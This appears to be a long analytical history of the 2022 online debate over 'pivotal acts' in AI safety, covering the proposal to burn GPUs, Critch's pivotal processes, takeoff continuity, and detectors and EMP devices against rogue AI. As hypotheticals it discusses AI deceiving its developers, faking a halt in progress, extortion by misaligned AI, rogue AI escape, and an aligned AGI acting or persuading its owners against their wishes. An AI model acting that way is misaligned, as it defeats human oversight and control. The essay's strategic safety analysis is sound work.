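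Alexander's version avoids some of Critch's objections but not the rest. A team that never planned the act has not spent years recruiting people who would tolerate it. But a norm that everyone knows about is still a conditional intention, and competitors can fear it as they would fear a plan. Every well-meaning laboratory with a strong enough AI would become a possible attacker. Good people also might not be happy to see one another win. Critch had described companies with rival theories of how to make AI safe, and two such companies can trust each other's motives while each expects the other's AGI to kill everyone.

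Alexander was more worried about a team that acted before it was sure its AI was aligned. He thought the team should weigh that risk against the risk of someone else building an unaligned AI while it waited, and he asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased in weighing the two. One reason is Critch's first argument, that a team that has waited years to make a difference will be impatient. Another is the unilateralist's curse. If several teams can act, the one that most overestimates the benefit acts first, even if no single team is biased. The curse matters less in the situation Alexander described, where one team may be the only one with the capability for a while.

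### An AGI that decides or advises

A reader on LessWrong doubted that the developer would decide whether a pivotal act happens, because an aligned AGI might carry one out whatever its creators thought. The reader argued that nobody can list in advance every bad side effect an AGI should avoid, so an aligned AGI will probably need a very general tendency to avoid them, and it's hard to see how that tendency could leave out the end of the world. The reader wasn't even sure that an aligned AGI could coherently be said to knowingly permit an avoidable existential risk. Any long-term task would also go badly if the world ended, so an AGI with such a task would have a reason to prevent that.

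The argument can also apply to an AGI that only gives advice. If it is aligned and understands the situation much better than its owners, it could talk reluctant owners into a necessary act or eager ones out of a disastrous one. Their initial attitude would then not affect what they finally did.

Even if this is right about the final decision, most of the harm Critch described would come years earlier, while a laboratory is hiring, its staff are changing jobs and its competitors are learning what it intends. No AGI would exist yet to reassure any of them. If the competitors respond by skipping safety work, the first AGI may not be aligned, and its skill at persuading its owners would then be dangerous.

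The reader also argued that other laboratories would anticipate an AGI that acts on its own, which is harder for Critch to answer. If they expect any aligned AGI to shut them down, a competitor's promise never to plan a shutdown won't reassure them. The promise might still make hiring and collaboration easier. It should also reduce the fear somewhat, because a stated plan to attack is probably more frightening than a theory about how aligned systems would behave.

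### Plans that combine technical and political means

The EA Forum commenter who argued that a plan with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa, did not think the choice lay between a lone laboratory and the world's governments. The commenter therefore advised making a dangerous AI only as strong as its job requires, just as a phone app should have only the permissions it needs, because a weaker and less general AI is safer to align and test. For some jobs, that might mean removing computer code from a language model's training data.

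On the political side, the commenter expected shocks to change officials' priorities without making them any smarter. Someone who had met everyone at the US Food and Drug Administration before COVID-19, and had factories and emergency trial designs ready, would have found it much easier to get a vaccine approved quickly. On this view, outsiders need to do less than Critch seemed to expect. They don't have to work out a good policy from a demonstration, as long as somebody gives them one while they are paying attention.

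The commenter had treated technical and political ability as two means to one end, so a team with unlimited technical ability would lose nothing by ignoring politics. Critch restated the trade-off as one between two ends, doing good alone and preserving consent. Technical ability contributes more to the first, he wrote in *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, and political ability more to the second. On his version, the same team could succeed completely at doing good and still violate everyone's consent. His decision to replace "legitimate" with "consensual" in the post fits this view.

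A reader on LessWrong proposed a compromise. A research group would develop safe AGI and try to convince governments to carry out Idea A, while keeping a unilateral shutdown in reserve in case AGI research spread unchecked. Someone replied that this was reasonable but might easily turn into the unilateral plan, because the group would have to judge when to use its reserve option and might use it too early. Persuasion could also mean anything from ordinary lobbying to an AGI secretly controlling the government, which may be no improvement on the original act. They noted that self-driving cars and advances in predicting protein structures had not made governments listen. A more persuasive demonstration might have to threaten something far more drastic, and could start an arms race. The reserve option would also frighten competitors who knew about it.

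Another suggestion was a contract in which developers would agree in advance to stop their own projects if the builder of the first AI asked them to. In return, the builder would treat them well. The builder would then have to stop only the few developers who had refused to sign. Such a contract would ease the racing problem, because developers who lost the race would no longer lose everything. It depends on the builder keeping its word when nobody can force it to.

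### Whether the leader has to stop the others

The EA Forum commenter thought that a safe AGI in the lead could protect people while other projects continued. The commenter also had to account for extortion, in which a misaligned AI threatens terrible harm unless the safe one gives up control.

The commenter did not see why this would favour the misaligned side by much. A safe AI could commit to severe retaliation, which makes blackmail less appealing. Very capable agents may refuse to give in to threats, especially if they have had time to commit to refusing, in which case nobody gains by threatening them. A world that has built one safe AI is also more likely to have good surveillance, or good tools for understanding what goes on inside an AI, so people might catch the plot early. The commenter agreed that attack is often easier than defence, but thought a leader far enough ahead could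 cope with some disadvantage.

This is the weakest part of the proposal. Deterrence works only on an attacker that has something to lose and that the defender can identify, and it must never fail against a weapon that could kill everyone. The commenter conceded that the lead might not last either. Whether less careful projects would overtake the safe one depends partly on how much the safe project's existing advantage speeds it up, and partly on how much help it gets from people who want a cautious project to stay ahead. Governments, investors and customers could give that help without banning anything, which is a much smaller step than the one Wentworth and Yudkowsky thought they would refuse to take.

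## Early June 2022: The strict definition and the proposal to drop the term

On 7 June 2022, seven weeks after Critch's first post, Raymond Arnold published *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a short LessWrong post asking people to read the Arbital entry in full. He kept seeing people use "pivotal act" for anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades, which was not what the term meant. Arnold had some complaints about Yudkowsky's definition, but he warned that people who argued with MIRI's circle without having read the entry might find the argument confusing. In the comments, Jan Kulveit made the more radical proposal to stop using the term.

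### Why Arbital guards the term

A guarded definition is a defence against people who claim that an event matters enormously and, when others show that it probably doesn't, say that it might still be relevant in some roundabout way. Arbital gives the example of a funder who fears that advanced AI will wipe out humanity and offers grants for "AI safety". Making something smarter than its makers safe is very hard, so an applicant may prefer to write a paper they are sure to finish, such as one on robotic vehicles putting truck drivers out of work. If the funder asks what this has to do with extinction, the applicant can answer that unemployment might slow economic growth, which might make countries more hostile to each other, which might make an AI arms race harder to prevent.

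Even if every step of that argument is true, many other things affect economic growth and the friendliness of nations, so helping displaced truckers would hardly change humanity's chances. Arbital calls this kind of argument a bait and switch, because the applicant attracts the funder with the fate of humanity and then delivers work on one of many things that contribute to the general good. Yudkowsky expected that if such arguments counted, the money would end up paying for research that universities would have done anyway.

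Arbital's example of a mathematical oracle is a harder case because it sounds much more relevant. Suppose researchers don't trust a powerful AI and restrict it so that it can only prove theorems they chose in advance, within Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. A computer checks each proof and then deletes it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. The oracle could greatly advance mathematics, which alignment research uses. But mathematics has many other sources of progress, and nobody has an obvious list of theorems whose provability would save the world. According to the entry, a reader may think of such a list tomorrow, and MIRI would then treat the oracle as a high priority.

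The contrasting example is an AI that cannot model human minds in detail but can build a device to scan brains and run them as simulations. Its operators upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them a century of working time in less than four days. The researchers still have to solve alignment, and they may fail. Without the AI, there would be no uploads, and the same fifty people would be racing the rest of the world at ordinary speed with little time to check their work. The uploading could plausibly, by itself, make the difference between a future with nearly all of its possible value and one with almost none.

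The definition also helps people who want to design an AI with limited abilities. A rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is safe, but nobody can save the world with it. Most tasks that would make a decisive difference seem to need broad abilities, which are dangerous, so the designers have to find a decisive task that needs as few of them as possible. If any useful task counted, they could settle for Google Maps, which helps researchers drive to work faster.

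Yudkowsky conceded that nobody would need this category if people could reliably quantify how much each project improves the long-run future, because they could then compare projects directly. The category's boundaries are also unclear. One of the entry's borderline cases is a gene therapy that brings everyone up to the equivalent of an IQ of 120. Another is a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies, so the regulation that Critch favoured might not clearly count as pivotal even if it succeeded everywhere.

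### When a delay counts

Bensinger qualified Arnold's complaint, writing that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with some way of turning the extra years into a very good long-term outcome. A six-year delay is enough if a second plan would succeed provided that humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives. Without such a plan, the delay has to last as long as necessary, for example until researchers have solved the full alignment problem. Bensinger liked that the acts he had seen Yudkowsky propose were open-ended in this way, because a fixed delay relies on people doing something very novel by a deadline, and they often miss it.

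Arnold answered that the people he had in mind had no second plan, and that this seemed to be news to them when he pointed it out in person. Another commenter's second plan was to delay AGI by ten years and use the time to solve alignment. The commenter expected alignment to be a lot easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but still too hard for OpenAI to solve in the lead of about six months they thought it had.

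Whether ten years would be enough depends on how fast the work goes. If, for illustration, researchers had a 5 percent chance of solving alignment each year, they would have a 40 percent chance of solving it within ten years and a 79 percent chance within thirty. Even the ten-year delay would then pass Arbital's test if humanity's chances were otherwise close to zero, because the test requires a drastic improvement, not certainty.

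### Objections to guarding a word

Several commenters accepted the concept but disliked how its proponents were protecting the term. One blamed the phrase itself, because "pivotal act" sounds like something a journalist might make up and people will naturally use it to exaggerate. This commenter suggested discussing a new concept under an obviously temporary name until its definition is settled, then deriving a dull term from the definition, such as "gigayear benefit" for actions that make a large difference in a billion years. Arnold mostly agreed, and thought that whoever coins jargon is responsible for choosing a term that can keep its meaning in ordinary conversation. He still thought guarded terms were a useful idea.

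Someone else wished the field used more acronyms, because nobody assumes they understand an acronym they have never seen. A commenter replied that acronyms soon become hard to tell apart. Another thought the whole effort was doomed because words always acquire new meanings, and advised writers to state the technical meaning when they first use the phrase.

The harshest critic stopped reading the Arbital entry partway through. Arbital's explanation of guarded terms says it is discourteous to stretch one, and the critic objected that a web page can't make something rude by declaring it so, because rudeness depends on much wider agreement. They also suspected that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage the entry reports were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. They decided to keep using the term as they heard others use it. Arnold found this reaction oversensitive. He replied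 that the term existed only because Yudkowsky had thought the concept important, so it seemed strange to refuse to find out what Yudkowsky meant. He added that Yudkowsky had apparently been writing background reading for a community he hoped to build, and that Arnold himself had put the entry in front of LessWrong's readers.

Guarding the definition does not seem to have worked. In November 2023, Johannes Mayer complained in *Pivotal Acts might Not Be What You Think they are* that many people still took a pivotal act to be some dystopian use of AGI to take over the world. MIRI's circle had itself narrowed the meaning as recently as late 2021.

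### Kulveit's case for dropping it

Kulveit did not dispute Arnold's account of what "pivotal act" meant, but he thought that even people who used the term exactly as Arbital defines it would think more clearly about AI risk without it. He wrote that the term introduces an artificial break into the space of possible actions and encourages people to look for heroic ones.

Arbital illustrates the break he had in mind with a deck of cards. A single card that shifts the aces from 10 to 90 percent red, the good colour, is pivotal. Eighty cards that each added one point would produce the same shift, but none of them would count as pivotal. In a later exchange under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Kulveit complained that the definition forbids people to ask which small shifts would together move the equilibrium. It would also exclude a process with an 80 percent chance of getting another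 fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. "Forbids" is too strong, because anyone can study such a process without calling it pivotal. But Arbital keeps the term strict in order to direct effort toward single decisive events, so people who follow the entry's advice will tend to neglect the small shifts.

Kulveit called the concept a "wrong-way reduction". In mathematics, a reduction replaces one problem with another whose solution would also solve the first, which helps when the new problem is easier. David Chapman's *Wrong-way reductions*, on his site Meaningness, describes replacements that are harder than the original problem or even impossible. People are tempted by them when the original problem is complicated and ambiguous, because the replacement is tidy, but they have to take it on faith that they can solve it. Reducing the risk from AI is extremely complicated and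 ambiguous, and thinking up nanobots that destroy GPUs is much more definite. But Kulveit judged that finding a pivotal act that works is harder than the original problem.

The April discussion of melting the GPUs gives him some support, because that simple act turned out to require permanently stopping the whole world from making new chips.

Kulveit's model for making a complex system safe was a nuclear power plant. Engineers intervene at a large fraction of the points where something could go wrong, rather than relying on one strong intervention at a single point, and they add layers of defence so that one failure doesn't cause the next. Heroism can still help. Firefighters might save a failing plant with emergency cooling, and a police squad that stormed the control room at Chernobyl and shut the reactor down properly would have prevented the disaster. But most of the safety of nuclear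 plants comes from the layers, and Kulveit believed the same would hold for AI.

So he preferred to look for what he called steering forces. People can choose a direction they want the world to move in and ask what kind of force might pull it that way, such as profit, culture or the usefulness of a technique. They can also ask who or what could exert that force, from a single engineer to a mathematical theory. His main example was that developers may increasingly want some parts of alignment because aligned systems perform better or alignment theory helps them design competitive products. He did not claim that this would be enough to make AI safe.

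Arnold said he was confused about AI strategy in general and was not committed to thinking in terms of pivotal acts. But he thought the concept was useful in one important way, because humanity has to get out of the acute risk period somehow, and many vague plans sound helpful but don't achieve this even when combined. Kulveit agreed that people should ask of any plan what safe end it implies, but he disagreed with the assumption, which he saw behind the term, that many small changes generally don't add up. In the deck of cards example they add up by assumption, but in the real world eighty small measures might reinforce each other or all fail against the same determined developer.

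### Bensinger's reply

Bensinger thought the argument for pivotal acts was quite strong. He argued that AGI would destroy the world by default, that various deliberate actions could prevent this, and that no smooth process would lead from 2022 to a wonderful future without any major action. Specifically, he expected humanity to die unless somebody used a new technology to prevent AGI from spreading.

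Bensinger found Kulveit's objections too general to bear on AGI. Heroic interventions may seldom fix complex systems, he argued, but people can't tell from that rule whether AGI is an exception, and if it is, those who relied on the rule would die. Kulveit had challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. Bensinger answered that AGI is new and that its effects depend on facts about computer science and how engineers work, not on how unrelated events turned out. He said that reasoning about AGI as just another complex event means throwing away nearly everything people know about it.

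Kulveit replied that Bensinger had distorted his view, which was that most safety comes from sources other than heroism, not that heroism never matters. He wanted to keep the details but describe the situation with continuous variables, whereas Bensinger and Yudkowsky tended to sort things into two categories. They would first divide acts into pivotal and non-pivotal, then AI systems into strong ones that can perform pivotal acts and weak ones that can't, and then research tools by which of these systems they work on. He expected this approach to fail but was glad for somebody to pursue it, and he wanted many other people to try something else.

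Bensinger also disagreed that pivotal acts were the harder problem. He thought their difficulty was just easier to see, because proposing one requires describing a specific sequence of events, and others can then find the step that fails, which they can't do with a vague plan. He granted that people can get specific too early, but thought the effective altruism movement had mostly made the opposite mistake and so avoided facing trade-offs and unpleasant facts.

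He is right that people found the gaps in the GPU example because it was specific. That doesn't count against Kulveit's power plant example, since engineers can describe layers of defence in as much detail as needed. But in these comments Kulveit didn't describe a particular set of layers for AI and had only suggested how people might look for some.

Kulveit also thought that Bensinger's statement about smooth processes combined two claims. One is that no gradual path from 2022 to safety exists, which he found highly implausible. The other is that gradual paths exist but humanity won't take one without serious deliberate effort, which he found plausible. He thought steering forces might become strong enough without any event that people at the time would recognise as important.

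Later in June, Kulveit and Bensinger disagreed about whether a pivotal act is a gamble. In a comment on Critch's second post, Kulveit wrote that people who think the world is almost certainly doomed may favour acts with very uncertain results because they have little to lose, while more optimistic people would be much less keen. Bensinger accepted this about gambles in general but didn't think it described his reasons. He argued that a good outcome requires many specific things to go right, so a pivotal act is less like a desperate gamble than like the key to a particular lock.

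The comparison explains why Bensinger wanted a pivotal act, but it does not show that trying one is safe. Someone who believes that a lock needs a key, and has several untested keys, is still gambling when they choose one if a wrong key could destroy the world. Bensinger's point holds best for an act that people have analysed closely enough to know what it would do. None of the proposals in these exchanges had been analysed that closely.

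### Smooth slopes and cliffs

On 13 June, between the two exchanges, Kulveit published *Continuity Assumptions*, a post on why such arguments make so little progress. It begins with two drawings of a cliff. One is a true step, where a quantity jumps from one value to another. The other looks the same from a distance but is a very steep slope. Kulveit thought that whether people expect steps or slopes was among the few main causes of all disagreement about AI safety. It affects how suddenly they expect AI to become powerful, develop general abilities, and learn to deceive.

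On a slope, an AI that tries to deceive its developers and does it badly will come before one that can deceive them without being caught. Developers can test for attempted deception throughout training and stop when the results begin to worry them. They probably get more than one try at alignment, and they may be able to use each system they have aligned to help align the next. With a true step, they usually discover the problem only when it is too late. Kulveit added that gradual change doesn't guarantee safety, because people could align every individual system almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

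One commenter tested this with a hypothetical AI that goes from the intelligence of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours. That is a slope, but it seemed to give the developers none of the benefits on Kulveit's list. Kulveit answered that they could still halt near the human level if their monitoring was fast enough, and that it might be, because a smaller AI disaster had already frightened people. The commenter actually expected the climb to take a year or two, and thought competition would rule out a pause. Another objected that a misaligned AI could pretend to have stopped improving. Others concluded that what mattered was whether change comes faster than people can respond, which can be true of a very steep slope as well as a step.

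The same commenter also argued that many of the dangers on Yudkowsky's list of lethalities don't depend on sudden jumps. However slowly AI improves, it eventually becomes able to kill everyone and to perform a pivotal act. The commenter understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that AI will be able to kill everyone before it can perform a pivotal act.

Kulveit asked in response whether they could drop pivotal acts from this discussion too. No single AI could kill everyone in 2022, and he suggested steering so that this remained true at every later stage. The commenter liked the goal but said people with AI assistance would have to prepare defences against hostile nanobots, engineered plagues, nuclear war started by deception, attacks on power grids, ecological collapse, captured military hardware and information warfare, each before an out-of-control AI could use it. If each of the seven defences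 independently had a 90 percent chance of being ready in time, the chance of all seven being ready would be 48 percent. The commenter thought humanity could probably survive one gap, unless it was in the defence against nanobots. The chance of at most one gap would be 85 percent, so layered defence does better if the layers can cover for each other.

### Where the arguments come from

Kulveit suspected that people's beliefs about steps and slopes come before their arguments for them. He compared a researcher's intuition to a neural network trained on a lifetime of scientific and mathematical reasoning, which a few new observations will hardly change. Somebody who feels that the world moves in jumps will be guided by that feeling when searching for arguments, and will mostly find ones that agree with it. Kulveit said this doesn't make the arguments wrong, but he pointed to a pattern in the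 views around MIRI. The same people expected a new kind of AI design to bring a sudden change, expected individual systems to jump in ability, and placed most of their hope in a sudden rescue. He took this correlation as a sign of a hidden common cause.

Bensinger denied having any such general outlook. He expected a sudden change because AGI is a powerful invention and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was not a small version of it. Nobody expects a washing machine to develop gradually out of a chariot, because they are different kinds of thing. He also thought that general ability follows from how much different problems have in common. A machine that multiplies two-digit and four-digit numbers can probably multiply three-digit numbers too. Similarly, it would be odd for an AI to be excellent at physics but unable to learn any chemistry. Humans learned both sciences without special brain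 machinery for either.

Bensinger said that his beliefs formed a pattern because some of them followed from others. He argued that an invention either works or doesn't, so there is a moment when it starts to work, and that general intelligence is very powerful once somebody has it. If AGI is therefore sudden and dangerous, people will have to act fast or die. He could reach this conclusion without a general preference for discontinuity.

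A correlation among beliefs doesn't show which explanation is right, since a shared intuition and a chain of inference would both produce it. The weakest link in Bensinger's chain is the step from a sudden AGI to the need for a pivotal act. It requires him to assume that no preparation made in advance will be enough, which Kulveit disputed. A reactor can fail within minutes, for example, but what protects people is mostly the safeguards engineers built years earlier. Kulveit's explanation, however, applies equally to people who expect gradual change, so it gives no reason to prefer their arguments.

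Kulveit expected the discussion to lead nowhere because the two sides started from such different assumptions. Bensinger was more hopeful. He thought Kulveit had misunderstood almost every part of his view and might come closer to it once he understood it. Kulveit then tried to state Bensinger's beliefs. Bensinger agreed that he expected AI systems to start working well far outside their training conditions, but he objected to the phrase "discovering a core of generality" because he thought it made an ordinary observation about overlapping skills sound mysterious.

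## Mid-June 2022: Critch's pivotal processes and the demand for a concrete one

On 17 June, four days after Kulveit's post on continuity, Critch published *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He agreed with his opponents that humanity was on a dangerous path and needed to pivot to a safer one. But he objected to relying on a single person, institution or AI system for the whole pivot, and suggested that many institutions could each contribute a part. Coordinating them would take effort, but he thought this approach might work better in practice and involve less extreme risk-taking.

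### One outcome, two ways to reach it

Critch uses "pivotal outcome" for a state of the world that puts humanity on a safe path, whoever brings it about. His example is an "AI immune system", a future in which the whole internet, including satellites and connected household gadgets, is much more secure. A worldwide network of devices can also shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI, meaning one that has escaped human control. The devices use non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, which are bursts of energy that disable electronics.

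If one institution imposed this system on the world, Critch would call that a pivotal act. If several states and companies separately put parts of it in place, he would call it a pivotal distributed process, or pivotal process for short. For instance, some might design and build the pulse devices while others installed them in their own jurisdictions.

The finished hardware could be identical in both cases; the difference is who agreed to it and who can switch it on. The distinction therefore answers objections to one actor having so much power, but not the objection that a worldwide network for disabling computers is a bad idea whoever owns it. Critch had already accepted tools of this kind in April, as long as the teams developing AGI weren't the ones planning to build them.

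One reader tested the definitions with a hypothetical LessWrong comment that shifts the discussion and leads, through a long chain of events, to humanity solving the alignment problem. The reader asked whether there was a pivotal outcome and, if so, what the pivotal act was. Under Critch's definitions, there was a pivotal outcome but probably no pivotal act, because the comment didn't produce the outcome by itself. The answer is less clear under Arbital's billion-year test, because the good future might never have happened without the comment.

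Critch asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system in his example would be enough to make humanity safe, though he said it would need many more details and improvements before that was true. He also said that reaching it through many institutions would be very difficult, and he did not predict that they would succeed. He claimed only that it is safer and more practical for many institutions to aim for such an outcome together than for one to aim for it alone.

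### The argument from weak acts

Critch took part of his case from Yudkowsky. In "AGI Ruin", published earlier that month, Yudkowsky had argued that there are no "pivotal weak acts". He wrote that no passively safe AI, meaning one too weak to do great harm even if nobody has aligned it properly, could stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later, because preventing that in the world as it is takes a lot of power. His example of a weak plan was to improve public debate by having GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had not yet released, argue about everything on Twitter in a scientifically literate way. He thought this would be cool but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

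Critch agreed with the passage and said it covered most of his own reasoning. He concluded that if any single act big enough to work is also dangerous, nobody should advocate that a single actor attempt one. Yudkowsky had concluded from the same premise that somebody must align an AI powerful enough for a dangerous act, such as burning all the world's GPUs. Critch was not sure whether Yudkowsky wanted AGI developers to plan on doing that. Yudkowsky had repeated his 2021 disclaimer earlier in the same list. Critch answered the more aggressive reading anyway, mostly by repeating what he had said in April about fear among competitors.

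The premise doesn't settle whether Critch or Yudkowsky was right. Yudkowsky's point is about how powerful the AI has to be, and a powerful AI is no safer because five institutions own it. If building the immune system required an AGI at any stage, such as one that rewrote the world's software, the participants would still have to align it. Critch's conclusion works best if the process is made up of many modest steps, none of which needs a dangerous AI.

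Yudkowsky's passage also addresses that. If people could achieve the outcome without powerful AI, they could start right away, but he thought they couldn't because other actors of about the same strength don't want the problem solved. Critch had argued in April that influential outsiders would change their minds as they saw what AI could do. The two men agreed about weak acts but disagreed about whether governments and companies would cooperate.

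### Whether a process is safer and easier

Critch argues that a process is safer because it can happen piecemeal, without changing the whole world at once. This is a real advantage for something like the immune system. If the pulse devices had a design fault, the first country to install them would discover it while the damage was still local, and the others could wait for a better version. A single institution that switched on a worldwide network in one day would find the same fault everywhere.

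But piecemeal and shared are separate properties. One institution can proceed in stages, and many governments can agree by treaty to switch on their devices at the same moment. Sharing the work makes a gradual approach more likely, because institutions move at different speeds, and it lets some of them refuse to continue after a bad result. Critch's argument would be stronger if it rested on that power to refuse, which people harmed by a lone institution don't have.

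A gradual process also protects people gradually. When only half the world has installed the devices, a rogue AI can still run in the other half. This gap is harmless unless someone builds an AI that dangerous before the process finishes, in which case it may be fatal.

Critch granted that an outcome is usually harder to achieve through a process involving many actors, but he thought pivotal outcomes were an exception. He argued that people in a shared process wouldn't constantly alarm others, as a small group intending to change the whole world by itself would. They also wouldn't have to fill a laboratory with AGI developers who think like "villains", a word he took from John Wentworth. Wentworth had argued in April that acting alone was far more likely to succeed.

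The second reason seems sound. Governments already employ police officers and soldiers who use force under the law, and the companies making the devices could hire ordinary engineers. None of them would need to believe they were entitled to break into a competitor's building for the good of humanity.

The first reason holds for the participants but is weaker for everyone else. If ten states agree to install pulse devices and an eleventh refuses, the eleventh faces a coalition that wants the ability to disable its computers. To that state, the process may look much like a unilateral plan backed by armies. Critch named two ways a process saves effort but did not estimate how hard coordination would be. He therefore gave readers a reason to think a process is easier than it first appears, but did not establish that it is easier than an act.

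A commenter who agreed with Critch added that advocating a pivotal act makes AI safety researchers' own work harder. They can make AGI safe only by influencing the people who develop it and make decisions about it, and those people will be less willing to trust or cooperate with a community that advocates a pivotal act, even if no laboratory adopts the plan.

### Yudkowsky asks who runs it

Yudkowsky replied by asking what "way more secure" meant, and whether AGIs with superhuman skill at security would have rewritten all the world's systems so that nobody could break into them even by exploiting flaws in the chips. He then asked Critch to talk about "the world global dictatorship" that would operate the pulse devices. He wanted to know how it would monitor every computer in the world, what violence it would inflict on countries that refused to let it monitor theirs, and whether it would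 use AI drones to kill political leaders who opposed the plan, so as to spare civilians. He also asked who would control the drones and whether the dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens.

He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are. A proposal sounds less frightening when its author leaves both it and the political process leading up to it vague, and he referred readers to George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language", which makes a similar complaint about political writing. Until Critch made his proposal more specific, nobody could tell whether it really was less scary.

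Critch's definition excludes part of what Yudkowsky described. A pivotal process has no single institution in charge of everything, so if a world dictatorship ran the devices, the system would be a pivotal act by Critch's standard. Each government could instead monitor the computers on its own territory, as it already inspects its power plants.

The question about countries that refuse is much harder to avoid. Suppose a rogue AI could operate from any country that stayed out, so every country with enough computing power had to join. If each country independently had a 95 percent chance of joining, five countries would all join about 77 percent of the time, twenty about 36 percent, and fifty about 8 percent. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because the most reluctant party decides the outcome. The participants can avoid this problem by coercing whoever refuses, but then they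 have to answer Yudkowsky's question about violence. In April, Critch had accepted some coercion without saying how much.

On these numbers, an outcome that needs only the few countries able to build or host the most powerful AI is far more achievable than one that covers the whole internet. Critch's example was probably a poor choice because it includes every satellite and household gadget and so needs almost everybody.

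Yudkowsky was right that vagueness made the plan sound gentler, but his own example, "Burn all GPUs," was also vague, since it made the destruction clear but not what would happen afterwards.

### Whether any sufficient plan is respectable

Another commenter tried to restate the exchange in terms of the Overton window, the range of proposals considered acceptable in public discussion. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky had written that all known pivotal acts were outside the window and that he expected them to stay there. The commenter read Critch's first post as arguing that strategies with any element outside the window aren't worth it, and his second as arguing that strategies entirely inside it can achieve some pivotal outcomes. Yudkowsky had then answered that the immune system was not an example of this.

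This can be read in two ways. The cautious reading is that neither Critch, nor Yudkowsky, nor the reader can currently name a strategy that would be sufficient and stay inside the window. That fits the thread, where nobody named one. The extreme reading is that no such strategy would work in the real world. That is a prediction about politics as much as technology, because the window moves. Critch's April proposal to show neutral outsiders what AI can do was an attempt to move it.

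The commenter invited readers to substitute a better description of the property that Critch disliked. Lack of consent is a good candidate, given how he had revised his April post. Consent and respectability often go together, but not always. A treaty under which every government put pulse devices in its own data centres would have sounded bizarre in 2022, though every signatory would have consented. A popular war is respectable in the country waging it, though the country under attack has not consented. If consent is the test, a plan's strangeness doesn't count against it, and Critch can look for a process among ideas that nobody yet takes seriously.

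### What the detector would have to recognise

Yudkowsky's question about security started a long technical exchange. He had mentioned Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that can let a program corrupt data it isn't allowed to change. A commenter called anonymousaisafety, who described a career spent on hardware and software systems, answered that people greatly overrate such attacks. The commenter said that Rowhammer works only under a long list of conditions. Dozens of researchers had reproduced it in the eight years since its discovery, but the commenter knew of no criminal or spy who had used it, though secret use was possible. The commenter also argued that engineers can already build effectively unhackable machines without a superhuman AGI, by giving them unchangeable software, very few inputs, and duplicate hardware that catches errors.

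This makes Critch's example more realistic than Yudkowsky had implied, but only for satellites and other equipment with one fixed job. Critch's secure internet would also have to include the computers most people want, which can install new programs and open any website.

The detector is harder to protect. Another participant suspected that anything clever enough to recognise a rogue AI would have to be large and complicated, and that such systems can be hacked. The engineer thought designers should worry about what an attacker can control rather than about complexity. A satellite can ignore every message that doesn't come from its owners, but a detector has to examine internet traffic that the rogue AI may have written.

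The engineer sketched a design to limit the damage. One group of computers would read the traffic and could send only short alerts in a fixed format to a separate supervising computer. A person would review each alert before the system acted. An attacker who took over the first group would not thereby gain control of the rest. But the detector could also fail to notice a rogue AI, and as the engineer put it, "this system doesn't need to be hacked in order to fail".

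The other participant then summed up the designers' choices as four options, all of them bad:

- The detector is imprecise and quick to act, so it shuts down computers everywhere.
- It is imprecise and reluctant to act, so a rogue AI can probably go unnoticed.
- It is precise and nobody updates it, so its designers must have solved a very hard problem once and for all, without testing it on the newest AI.
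- It is precise because its designers keep updating it, so they have to defend everyone who writes and delivers the updates against continual attack.

An invented example shows how accurate a system must be to count as "precise" here. Suppose it watches ten billion connected devices and wrongly flags each one, on average, once in ten thousand years. Even at that low error rate, it would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. If it watched only ten thousand large data centres with the same error rate, it would produce one false alarm a year, which a human reviewer could examine carefully. A narrower system therefore avoids the first option much more easily, but it would miss any AI that can run on smaller machines.

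Neither participant was convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes a recognisable kind of behaviour. The engineer asked how the system would tell a rogue AI from human hackers, an intelligence agency, or researchers who break into systems to test them. Government advisers would face the same difficulty. In an exercise from the *Infinite Potential* series run by RAND, a Californian think tank, players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was responsible, because the international response depended on it.

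The engineer also questioned the pulse devices, believing that a non-nuclear pulse still requires a chemical explosive. If so, Critch had described something close to a missile that fires at suspicious computers, and a system in the United States that located the rogue AI in China or Russia might have to fire into another country. Critch's distributed version partly avoids this problem, since each government would install devices on its own territory, so none would need to fire abroad. But every government would then have to let a detector disable its own computers, including those running an AI that the government had built and wanted to keep.

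Researchers have since begun to study such measures more carefully. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) is a preliminary study of three responses to a rogue AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools. Vermeer chose extreme measures that one actor could in principle carry out alone and at short notice, so he treats the pulse as a last resort rather than a safeguard that many countries have built in advance. Vox reported his complaint that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without enough thought. That criticism applies to Critch's placeholder as much as to Yudkowsky's GPU example.

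### The missing process

The most important objection in the thread came from a commenter who wanted the debate to be about specific outcomes. The commenter argued that acts and processes can probably reach different sets of outcomes, so it makes little sense to fix the outcome and compare the two ways of reaching it. Any advantages processes have in the abstract don't matter if no good concrete process exists.

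The commenter compared Critch's example with the stereotypical pivotal act, after which nobody else has the hardware to build an AGI. To the commenter, it was clear why that world would be safe from AGI and how an act using an AGI could in principle produce it, but not that a process could produce it, or that the immune system was achievable or sufficient. The disagreement probably depended on how much people can accomplish through persuasion, regulation and other shared means, and on how much of the world has to change before it is safe. The commenter thought people could discuss both questions more productively if they had a real proposal. The commenter agreed that a process would be preferable if one was possible, and wasn't certain that the transition had to be a surprise by a single actor, but knew of no alternative as concrete.

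This is a reasonable place to put the burden of proof, because Critch had asked readers to assume that the immune system would be sufficient, and comparing two routes is of little use if one of them would not work. It is less fair to treat the destruction of GPUs as a complete plan that a process has to match. That act has a clear goal, but nobody in the April discussion had identified a limited AI that could achieve it and make the result last.

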